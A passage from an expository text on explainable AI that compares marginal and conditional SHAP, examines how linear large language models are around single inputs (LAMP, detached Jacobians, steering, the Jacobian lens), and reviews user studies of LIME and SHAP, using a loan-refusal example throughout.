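Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version with an argument about causes. Age may influence credit history in the world, but the program receives two separate numbers, and anyone can change one without changing the other. To find the effect of some inputs, one should set them and leave the rest distributed as before. In the notation of causal inference, this is

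E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

where "do" means setting a value instead of observing it. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Computing it requires no knowledge of how income, debt and age affect each other in real life.

The conditional version can give a nonzero value to a feature that the model ignores. This does not break the dummy axiom, which assigns zero to a player who never makes a difference, because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the axiom applies to the game and not to the model. In the conditional game, learning x₂ changes the expected output, so x₂ is not a dummy even though the model ignores it. Only the marginal version guarantees zero for every feature that the model ignores.

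Refusal notices must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored, but a lender that used conditional SHAP could name a factor that its model never received.

Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional SHAP on linear models, using simulated data and recordings of smartphone movements. The marginal values had smaller errors, but they defined the correct attribution by the usual formula for contributions in a linear model, which marginal SHAP reproduces. The experiments therefore measure how far conditional values can be from that formula, but they cannot establish that it is the right target.

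### Faithful to the data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, make the opposite assumption. They treat the conditional version as the definition of SHAP and look for better ways to compute it. They measure error in their experiments as the distance from exact conditional values, so their results cannot settle the dispute either.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make a more independent argument in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They point out that two models with the same outputs on all realistic inputs always get the same conditional explanations, but may get different marginal ones. A developer can therefore abuse marginal explanations by building a model that makes objectionable decisions but gets harmless-looking explanations.

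Frye and colleagues also tested explanations on data they had built so that the right answer was known. Each data point had 20 features. In ordinary points, all 20 were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the other fifteen. A tree-based detector identified every outlier. An explanation passed if it gave those five features the five highest scores.

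Marginal explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often. Marginal explanations do badly because filling in the missing features of a point near 0 with values from a point near 1 creates a new outlier, and the detector responds to it.

The test was strict, since a random ranking would pass it only once in 15,504 tries. Outlier detection is also an especially hard case for the marginal version, because the detector is designed to react to unusual combinations. Still, the test shows that impossible inputs can spoil a model's explanation even when the model makes no mistakes on real inputs.

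In another experiment, they trained a random forest to predict whether a person had used LSD, based on ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the first forest's conditional SHAP values, averaged over many people. This helps to show that, for an accurate model, conditional values measure how much information each feature carries about the outcome, whether or not the model uses that feature directly.

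### Estimating the conditional distribution

The marginal version needs only a sample of reference people, but the conditional version needs people who share the applicant's known values. If those values include an exact income and debt, there may be no such people, so someone has to estimate what they would look like.

Aas and colleagues tried several ways to estimate the conditional distribution. One assumes that the features follow a joint bell curve, which gives a formula for it. Another, the Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the bell curve only for the dependence between features. A third weights real records by how close they are to the applicant on the known features. This third method works well when few features are known, so they also combined it with the others. The table shows average errors for a tree-based model of ten skewed features.

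| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP (marginal) | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Bell curve | 0.377 |
| Weighted real records | 0.307 |
| Real records for up to three known features, bell curve for more | 0.199 |

TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for decision trees. Its designers meant it to account for some of the dependence between features, but here it was no better than KernelSHAP. Frye and colleagues likewise found that TreeSHAP roughly tracked the marginal values. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, KernelSHAP was less accurate than every conditional estimator once the correlation exceeded just 0.05.

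Aas and colleagues also explained predictions of mortgage default based on 28 features of customers' bank accounts. They added up the SHAP values within groups of correlated features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. Nobody knows the exact conditional values for real customers, so this example shows only that the choice of method can reverse an explanation.

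Frye and colleagues instead trained a second neural network to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs. On the drug data, its mean squared error was 0.0441, close to the lowest possible value of 0.0436, compared with 0.0634 for the marginal method, but every new model needs its own network. They also tried a network that fills in the missing features and can serve many models. Its error was 0.0536, and it needed about ten times as many runs of the explained model.

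All these estimators add a source of error that the marginal version avoids. If the estimated distribution is wrong for people like the applicant, the SHAP values will be wrong too, and the applicant cannot tell.

### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the goal. Someone who wants to understand a particular model should use the marginal version, and someone who wants to learn about the world through a model may prefer the conditional one.

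For the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. It had to, because setting a feature to its average changes the model's log odds by exactly the feature's marginal SHAP value. The experiment illustrates what marginal values are for, but real applicants can seldom change one feature to its average without changing others.

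For the second purpose, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP did, because it credited genes that the Lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

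But a different kind of regression, the Elastic Net, did about as well with marginal SHAP because it spreads its weights over correlated genes. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A researcher studying the genes may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

Conditional values also depend on which unused features the analyst includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit although the model did not use it, and the other features received less credit.

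An auditor might want this behaviour, since a model that never receives a protected characteristic can still depend on it through correlated features. Kumar and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement about whether such indirect influence should count. A conditional value doesn't show whether the model received the characteristic, so the auditor also needs the marginal value. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the Shapley value so that one explanation covers both the model and the dependencies between features. In the matching-columns example with f = x₁, the correlation moves half the credit from x₁ to x₂.

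### The choice of reference data

Both versions average over reference data, and changing the reference people can change the explanation even if the model is linear and its features are independent. The largest loan on offer is half of income minus a quarter of debt, so an applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $20,000 can borrow $15,000. Suppose the average applicant earns $38,000 and owes $28,000, while the average approved applicant earns $60,000 and owes $16,000. With all applicants as the reference, the SHAP values are +$1,000 for income and +$2,000 for debt. With approved applicants as the reference, they are −$10,000 and −$1,000.

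| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan on offer | $12,000 | $26,000 |
| Contribution of income | +$1,000 | −$10,000 |
| Contribution of debt | +$2,000 | −$1,000 |
| This applicant's loan on offer | $15,000 | $15,000 |

This person's income helps slightly when the reference group is all applicants, but it is the main reason for a small loan when the reference group is approved applicants. The model's slopes are the same in both cases. A lender that is allowed to choose the reference group can therefore choose which explanation the applicant sees.

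Restricting the reference data can also create correlations. Approved applicants with low incomes usually have low debts, because the lender would otherwise have refused them. Income and debt may therefore rise together among approved applicants even if they are independent among all applicants. The marginal and conditional versions would then agree if the reference data included all applicants, but not if it included only approved ones.

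Aas and colleagues describe LIME as using a narrower comparison than SHAP. To explain a driver's predicted crash risk, SHAP compares it with the average for all drivers, while LIME compares it with the average for similar drivers. With LIME's default settings, though, many of the altered copies it generates are not similar to the driver being explained.

Other common references are an input of all zeros, the average input and, for images, a blurred copy. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report the value function and the reference along with the attributions. Without that information, a reader of the loan example could not tell whether −$10,000 for income meant the applicant earned less than most people or only less than those who got loans.

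### Rankings that change with retraining

If two features carry almost the same information, training may settle on either. With matching columns, f = x₁ and f = x₂ are equally accurate, but marginal SHAP gives all the credit to the first column in one model and to the second column in the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about this problem. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value, and uses three definitions:

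- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features without ties. Bilodeau and colleagues used the word in a different sense.

The theorem assumes the *Rashomon property*, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model relies more on the first and another more on the second. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

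To prove this, suppose the two features are income and the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one first, say income, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But some model relies more on the ratio, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definitions, since one fixed list cannot match two models that differ. Caraker and colleagues say the theorem is not a criticism of SHAP. A lender that wants to explain only the model it uses can give up stability. The theorem matters more to a researcher who trains one model and presents its ranking as a finding about the data.

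Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on breast cancer data using gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another. Two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, did so in only 2%, because one of its features was clearly more important. Of all feature pairs, 37% changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. That share fell to 23% when every model had the same training and test data, so part of the instability came from changes in the data. In a survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings.

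Boosting is prone to this problem because whichever of two correlated features it chooses first absorbs much of their shared signal. An idealised formula in the paper gives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between their attributions, or 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. This greatly exaggerates the imbalance found in simulations, where the trees used one feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on the trees' depth.

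The proposed remedy, DASH, averages the importance scores of at least 25 separately trained models and reports a tie when it cannot separate two features. It does not change the lender's own model. In simulations, DASH reduced the rate at which features within correlated groups changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the two measurements of cell size, the rate was still 30% with 25 models. The reported rate with 50 models is zero, but the researchers had only 50 models for this test, so they could probably compute only one average. Their formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models.

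When the two columns match, averaging the marginal SHAP values of f = x₁ and f = x₂ gives ½ for each feature, as conditional SHAP does for either model. Caraker and colleagues argue that switching to conditional SHAP does not avoid the theorem when the two features have equal effects. They are right about the features' ranking when the correlation is imperfect, but the two values become much closer. At a correlation of 0.98, conditional SHAP gives 0.51 and 0.49 at (1, 1), with the larger value for whichever feature the model uses, while marginal SHAP gives 1 and 0. Their experiment on this question used the software's interventional mode, which computes marginal values, so it does not test conditional SHAP.

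Caraker and colleagues suggest that a refusal notice should name income and the debt ratio jointly when their ranking is unstable. That would fairly describe what lenders' data can show. But if the model that refused the applicant relied mostly on income, a notice that gives the debt ratio equal weight describes other models the lender could have trained instead.

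## Are language models close to linear around one input?

Explaining a model by its best linear fit would be especially valuable for large language models, because nobody can understand them by reading their billions of parameters. But it helps only if a model's output stays close to linear over changes large enough to matter to the user. In measurements so far, linear fits have often missed most of the variation in a model's answers, and the effect of a change inside the model has usually been proportional to the size of the change only over a short range.

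### What an analyst can alter

A language model splits its input text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, uses 3,072 numbers per token. A stack of layers, 28 in this model, then updates these lists step by step. The model uses the final layer's list to score every token that could come next.

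An analyst can alter the words, their embeddings or the *activations*, which are the lists of numbers inside the layers. Words change only in discrete steps, such as deleting "good" or replacing it with "decent", so there is no gradient with respect to a word. Embeddings can change by any amount and do have gradients, but almost no nearby points correspond to actual words.

Activations can also change by any amount, and researchers often alter them to influence a model's behaviour. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common ways of altering them often push a model into states it does not reach naturally. As with the 22-year-old who has 30 years of credit history, the model's response may then reveal little about how it handles real inputs.

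### Altering the model's stated reasons

*LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) alters the importance that a model assigns to its own reasons. It needs only the model's written answers, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

1. Ask the model for a probability, such as the chance that a film review is positive, along with five reasons and an importance weight for each. Do this ten times, have the model merge the 50 reasons into five, and ask it to weight those.
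2. Multiply each weight by a random number between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.
3. Send the text, the reasons and the new weights back to the model, and ask for a new probability. Repeat this for 50 sets of weights.
4. Fit a linear function of the weights to the probabilities by least squares.

The table shows the average R² for four models on three tasks: judging film reviews, separating controversial prompts from harmless ones, and spotting hateful comments.

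| Model | Film reviews | Controversial prompts | Hateful comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The fits therefore leave between 58% and 84% of the variation unexplained. Some of the R² is also due to chance, since fitting five irrelevant weights to 50 random answers would give an R² of about 0.10 on average.

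A low R² can result from noise as well as curvature. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and no function of the weights can predict this random variation. The noise lowers R² most when the model's probability is near 0 or 1, because the probability then hardly responds to the weights. For GPT-4.1-mini's judgements of film reviews, R² was 0.59 when the probability was between 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.39 when it was closer to 0 or 1. Sending the same weights several times would show how much of the unexplained variation is noise.

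Chen and colleagues also ran a statistical test for curvature on 529 of the fits and detected none in 466. This is weak evidence of linearity. The test adds the data points one at a time and checks whether the prediction errors tend to have the same sign, so it can easily miss a curve unless the points are sorted along it. Noise makes a curve even harder to detect.

### LAMP's radius

To choose δ, Chen and colleagues estimate the error of the linear fit as

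‖H‖²δ⁴ ÷ 36 + τ² ÷ (nδᵈ)

where H is the table of second derivatives, ‖H‖ is its overall size, τ is the typical size of the random errors in the answers, n is the number of altered copies and d is the number of reasons. The first term is the error from curvature and the second is the error from noise. The total is smallest at

δ* = (9dτ² ÷ (n‖H‖²))^(1/(4 + d))

With five reasons, the exponent is 1/9, so doubling the curvature shortens the radius by only 14%. Noisier answers lengthen the radius, so a large δ* can indicate noisy answers rather than a linear model.

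The formula is also approximate. Chen and colleagues derived the noise term for fitting a constant and, by analogy, used it for fitting a line. With five reasons, estimating H means fitting 20 coefficients to about 50 noisy answers. Discarding the copies beyond δ*, at most about 8% of all copies, raised R² by 0.01 to 0.16.

A better test is whether the fits predict how a model responds to a different text. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each text to strengthen some of the reasons and weaken others. They then got new weights and a new probability from the classifier, and used the linear fit to predict the probability from the weights. The mean squared error was between 0.004 and 0.076, whereas always predicting 0.5 mostly gave an error between 0.12 and 0.23. But they did not compare the fits with the simplest alternative, predicting that the probability stays the same. A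 light rewrite seldom turns a negative review into a positive one, so that prediction might have been just as accurate.

Even a perfect linear fit would not show how the model reached its original answer. A large coefficient may only show that the model follows a prompt to give a reason more weight. Chen and colleagues therefore present LAMP as a check on whether a model's predictions are consistent with its stated reasons.

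### Weights for single words

The same study tested LIME-style and SHAP-style explanations, which give each word a weight. The table shows the range of squared errors across the four models when each method's fit predicted the probability for a rewritten text.

| Method | Film reviews | Controversial prompts | Hateful comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 0.009–0.043 | 0.007–0.076 | 0.004–0.072 |
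| SHAP | 0.010–0.029 | 0.038–0.246 | 0.080–0.173 |
| LIME | 0.361–0.721 | 0.242–0.424 | 0.129–0.305 |

SHAP was more accurate than LAMP for two of the four models on film reviews and less accurate in the other ten comparisons. Its errors also varied much more from text to text than LAMP's did.

LIME did worse on film reviews than always predicting 0.5, but the test was unfair because it used only 50 altered copies of each text. The public LIME software makes 5,000 for tabular data. The test also fitted one weight per word without a penalty on large weights. A film review often has more than 50 distinct words, in which case many different sets of weights fit the model's 50 outputs perfectly, and the data can't be used to tell which set is right. Yet the study reports an R² of 0.26 to 0.41 for LIME on film reviews, so those figures presumably come from a different calculation.

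Chen and colleagues compared LAMP with Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's internals, on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. LAMP had the higher R², at 0.41 and 0.37 against 0.26 and 0.22, but as with LIME and s-LIME, these figures come from different neighbourhoods and are not directly comparable. Integrated Gradients had about a fifth of LAMP's error on rewritten texts, though the difference was not statistically significant.

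Gradients also take much less computation than deleting words. PaperNotes' *Jacobian Scopes* describes a 2026 method that scores every token with a single backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. The method projects the Jacobian of the model's final activation onto a chosen direction. Depending on the direction, the scores measure each token's influence on one candidate word, the whole set of predicted probabilities or the model's confidence. Like any gradient, these scores describe the effects of small changes to the embeddings, whereas deleting a word is a large change.

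### A matrix that is exact at one input

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, found a way to write a language model's output for one text as an exact linear function of its embeddings. Each operation in the models he studied multiplies its input by something that itself depends on the input. If we freeze that multiplier at its current value, the operation becomes linear. Golden does this for three kinds of operation:

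- *Gates*, which scale a number up or down. A common one, called Swish, computes x × s(x), where s is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Golden freezes s(x).
- *Normalisation*, which divides a list of numbers by a measure of their typical size. Golden freezes the divisor.
- *Attention*, which mixes information from different tokens in proportions that depend on the text. Golden freezes the proportions.

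With these parts frozen, standard gradient software computes one matrix per token, which Golden calls the *detached Jacobian*. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the model's final activation. For models of up to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the relative error of this sum was below 10⁻¹³, essentially the computer's rounding error.

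For any function and any nonzero input, some matrix turns the input into the output exactly, so this precision is not evidence that the models are nearly linear. In the loan example, a weight of 1.5 points per thousand dollars gives the correct score of 60 at an income of $40,000. But the slope at that income is 1.25, and at $50,000 the weight gives 75 points instead of the correct 70.

The ordinary Jacobian includes the effect of the input on the multipliers, which the detached Jacobian leaves out. The difference is visible in a single Swish gate:

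| Input | Output | Frozen multiplier | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 0.881 | 1.091 |
| −3 | −0.142 | 0.047 | −0.088 |

In both rows, the frozen multiplier times the input gives the output. Raising the input from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.109, as the slope predicts, while the frozen multiplier predicts 0.088. At −3, the multiplier is positive, although a small increase in the input lowers the output. The gap is even larger for normalisation. Doubling every number in a list leaves the normalised list unchanged, but freezing the divisor would double the normalised list too.

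The detached Jacobian therefore measures how much each token contributes to the final activation, and these contributions add up to it exactly. The ordinary Jacobian instead describes how the output responds to small changes in the embeddings, and multiplying it by the embeddings does not come close to reproducing the output.

Golden states that a short distance from the input the detached Jacobian "will be extremely different", and he calls the models "pointwise linear". An earlier version of the paper had the more misleading title *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. He adds that nearby points matter less for language models because real inputs use only the embeddings of actual tokens. But replacing even one word changes the embeddings, and the old matrix does not predict the new output. The user would have to run the model again to get it.

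The matrices can still help researchers study how a model builds a particular prediction. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest patterns in the matrices correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". In a small pilot, Golden took a matrix from "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the activations for unrelated texts. One model then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the name of the bridge.

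### How far a model can be pushed

Researchers *steer* a language model by adding a vector to its activations. The vector might be the average difference between the activations for positive and negative texts. Researchers often assume that doubling the vector doubles its effect, which is the same assumption behind a linear explanation.

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* (2026) estimates how far this assumption holds. For a push of strength r, the change in the model's prediction error is approximately

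ar + br²/2 + cr³/6

where a, b and c are the first, second and third derivatives along the direction. Only the first term is proportional to the push. The estimated radius is the strength at which the other two terms, with their signs ignored, add up to a chosen fraction t of the first:

|b|r/2 + |c|r²/6 = t|a|

Suppose a = 1, b = 4 and c = 12. The radius is 0.21 with the default tolerance of t = 0.5, and 0.05 with t = 0.1. At a strength of 1, the linear term is 1 and the other two terms are each 2, so the slope would predict a fifth of the change.

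The analysis covers eight models with at most 3 billion parameters, 120 inputs per model and seven methods for finding directions. The correlation between the estimated radius and the measured one ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. At the usual strength of 1, the effect was no longer proportional to the strength for 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method. *Attribution patching*, which uses the gradient to estimate the effect of an internal change without making it, captured only 23% to 47% of the actual effect.

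The 92% figure depends partly on units. A direction ten times as long has a tenth of the radius, so a strength of 1 is a larger change along some directions than others. The formula also leaves out terms beyond the third. The earlier bound based on β, the limit on how fast a gradient changes, covers the whole error, and *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proves a version of it for changes to a model's activations. *RealControlBench* (2026) warns that such bounds can become too loose to be useful once a change moves the model far from where the analyst measured it.

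The radius within which a linear approximation holds depends on the direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured curvature in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four kinds of behaviour and three layers per model. In each of the 36 cases, the largest estimated curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. If two directions have the same slope and only the second derivative matters, a 50-fold difference in curvature means a 50-fold difference in radius. A small part of a direction can account for much of its curvature. Removing the most curved components reduced a typical steering direction's squared length by only 1% to 5%, but lowered the upper limit on its curvature by a median factor of 4.

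The slope at a model's natural activations can also be unrepresentative of its behavior nearby. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) rotates activations away from their natural values in four models of similar size. The amount by which a layer lengthens an activation often has a small peak at the natural value. The slope is zero at a peak, so a linear explanation would miss the decline on either side.

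Steering can work well outside the linear range. In a test of making a model forget dangerous knowledge, the standard push was between 3 and 54 times the estimated radius of that range, depending on the tolerance. It removed the knowledge and kept the model's other abilities above the required level, while pushes based on the radius did worse on both counts. A researcher who only wants a result can find a good strength by trial and error, but cannot then cite the slope to explain it.

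### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use Jacobians to find out which words a model's internal activity disposes it to say. For each layer, they compute

J = E[∂(final activation at a later or the same token) ÷ ∂(activation at this layer)]

where the average E is over token positions and 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final activation into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words, and they call the method the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens.

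Neuronpedia's guide to the method, *Jacobian lens*, gives an example in which an open Qwen model correctly answers how many legs the animal that spins webs has, without writing any intermediate steps. The lens is a way to look for an unspoken step such as "spider". In one test, Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

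Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped the lens direction for the chosen item with the direction for another item. The new item then entered the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. They also split the model's full representation of each item into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part succeeded in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder, although the first part held only 6–7% of the variance. This is good evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses when it reports its choice. It does not show that the model responds linearly, because a swap is a large change and the test checks only the ranking of the answers.

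Like SmoothGrad, the lens averages gradients, but over ordinary text instead of noisy copies of one input. That makes J a global linear approximation to the model's later layers. If a direction raises the score of "bank" in texts about money and lowers it equally in texts about rivers, the average effect is zero, although the direction affects the score in both. Gurnee and colleagues average across texts to separate what a model is generally disposed to output from how it uses a concept in one text.

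They describe the lens as imperfect because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* likewise distinguishes the space that the lens directions define from the model's actual working space, which the lens directions may only approximate. If a lender used a language model to read applications, the lens might show that the concept "fraud" was active in the model when it refused someone, but it would not show how much a higher income would have helped.

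## Do LIME and SHAP help the people who use them?

Defenders of LIME and SHAP can accept much of the mathematical criticism and still argue that an imperfect explanation is better than none. Experiments with users can test that claim. The evidence that these methods help is strongest for people looking for faults in a model and weaker for people deciding whether to trust a prediction. An applicant who wants to overturn a refusal usually needs something else.

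### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to test LIME. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

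| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is good evidence that LIME can point people to a fault. The first is harder to interpret, because the test did not include a good classifier. If highlighted patches make people trust any classifier less, trust in this one would have fallen too. The test also had no group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and 12 students had already worked out the answer from the photographs alone.

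Two other experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues are closer to real work. Both used a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. It had learned clues that had nothing to do with religion, such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. The researchers made a second version after removing many such clues by hand. The first version was more accurate on posts from the original source (94.0% against 88.6%) but much less accurate on web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%).

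In each condition, 100 crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw explanations from both versions of the classifier and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. Most correctly chose the second version, and more did so with LIME than with a simpler method that removed the most influential words until the prediction changed. Someone who chose by accuracy on the original posts would have picked the wrong version.

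In the other experiment, workers read LIME's explanations of the first version and marked words for deletion. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, showed the new explanations to more workers and repeated the process. Accuracy on the web pages improved, and each round took a worker only 3.6 minutes on average. This is stronger evidence than the husky test because it measures the classifier's accuracy instead of people's opinions of the classifier. But every worker had LIME's explanations, so we cannot tell how well they would have done with a plain list of common words. The workers also knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and few loan features are so obviously irrelevant.

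### More trust, but not always for good reasons

Explanations can also raise trust without being informative. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) tested people on detecting deception in text with a machine's help. Highlighting the words that influenced the machine's predictions made people trust those predictions more, but highlighting the same number of random words also raised trust significantly.

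*CX-ToM* (2021) reports an image-recognition experiment with 120 people. Maps of the important parts of an image did no better than showing the system's answers without explanation, either in how well founded people's trust was or in how far they relied on the system. The researchers suggest that the maps helped people see which parts of the image the system had used but not how it had reached its answer. They were testing their own rival method, so other researchers should repeat the comparison.

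Experts have trouble with these tools too. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues reported that data scientists over-trusted interpretability tools and misread their displays, including SHAP's. Guides for users can add to the confusion. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend SHAP and LIME to clinical researchers for building trust and supporting clinical judgement. They sensibly warn that SHAP values describe associations, not causes, but they wrongly state that SHAP assumes features contribute independently to predictions. SHAP allows for joint effects and splits them between the features, as it did with income and debt in the loan example.

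### How often the methods disagree

People who use several explanation methods often find that they disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought that the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

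Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. The last column of the table gives their values for the slopes and contributions of the refused applicant from the first section. The slopes were 1.25 for income, −2.5 for debt and 2 for credit history, and the contributions were −10, 0 and −14. The first four measures use only the two features with the largest absolute values on each list.

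| Measure | What it measures | Slopes against contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that are on both lists | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | Share on both lists in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share on both lists with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two full rankings, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
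| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0.33 |

Krishna and colleagues count a disagreement as meaningful when the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any other measure is below 0.75. In the loan example, the two lists fall below these thresholds on all six measures, although both correctly describe the same three-term formula.

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on trained models, including a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features. For that network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but it compared only the top five features, and two random lists of five out of seven would share 71% on average. Random sampling can't explain much of the disagreement, because the researchers computed this network's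 SHAP values exactly and gave the other methods enough samples for their results to settle.

Disagreement was worse for a classifier of news articles. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole patches. The patches came from maps that outline objects, so there were probably few per photograph, which makes agreement easier. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

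### What disagreement proves

On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Han and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, since the first pair estimates slopes and the second estimates contributions.

When the two methods disagree, their lists therefore cannot both answer the same precise question, but this does not prove that either method has made a mistake or that the model is faulty. A user who wants to know the effect of a small raise can discard a list of contributions, however carefully it was computed. If two runs of LIME disagree about the same input, at least one of them is inaccurate, because both are supposed to estimate the same numbers.

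Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than users may hope. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure nearly the same thing, so getting the same ranking from both adds little support for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and treats explanations as one signal among several for checking a model. But slopes and contributions differ even for a linear model, so a developer who trains for agreement should first choose methods that ought to agree.

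### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews, to choose between conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. The researchers picked pairs of explanations that disagreed strongly and showed five pairs to each person. People chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and they chose Gradient × Input in 7% of those that involved it.

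They gave three main kinds of reason. In 33% of cases, they preferred a method for its theory, its stability or how new it was. In 32%, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, and in 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data. None of these reasons concerns what the person wanted to find out. Relying on intuition is especially risky when looking for a model's faults. For example, someone who expected the husky classifier to look at the animal would have rejected the explanation that highlighted the snow.

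Fourteen participants said they had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no clear way to settle them, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The last idea is the most promising, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that researchers have proposed so many measures of faithfulness that users do not know which to choose. Han and colleagues showed that a test that deletes features favours methods that delete features, so users who choose a measure face the choice between explanation methods again.

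### A refusal over €10 a month

A data scientist can compare explanation methods, but a person refused by an automated system usually receives only one explanation, from the organisation that refused them. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may give that person the right to contest the decision.

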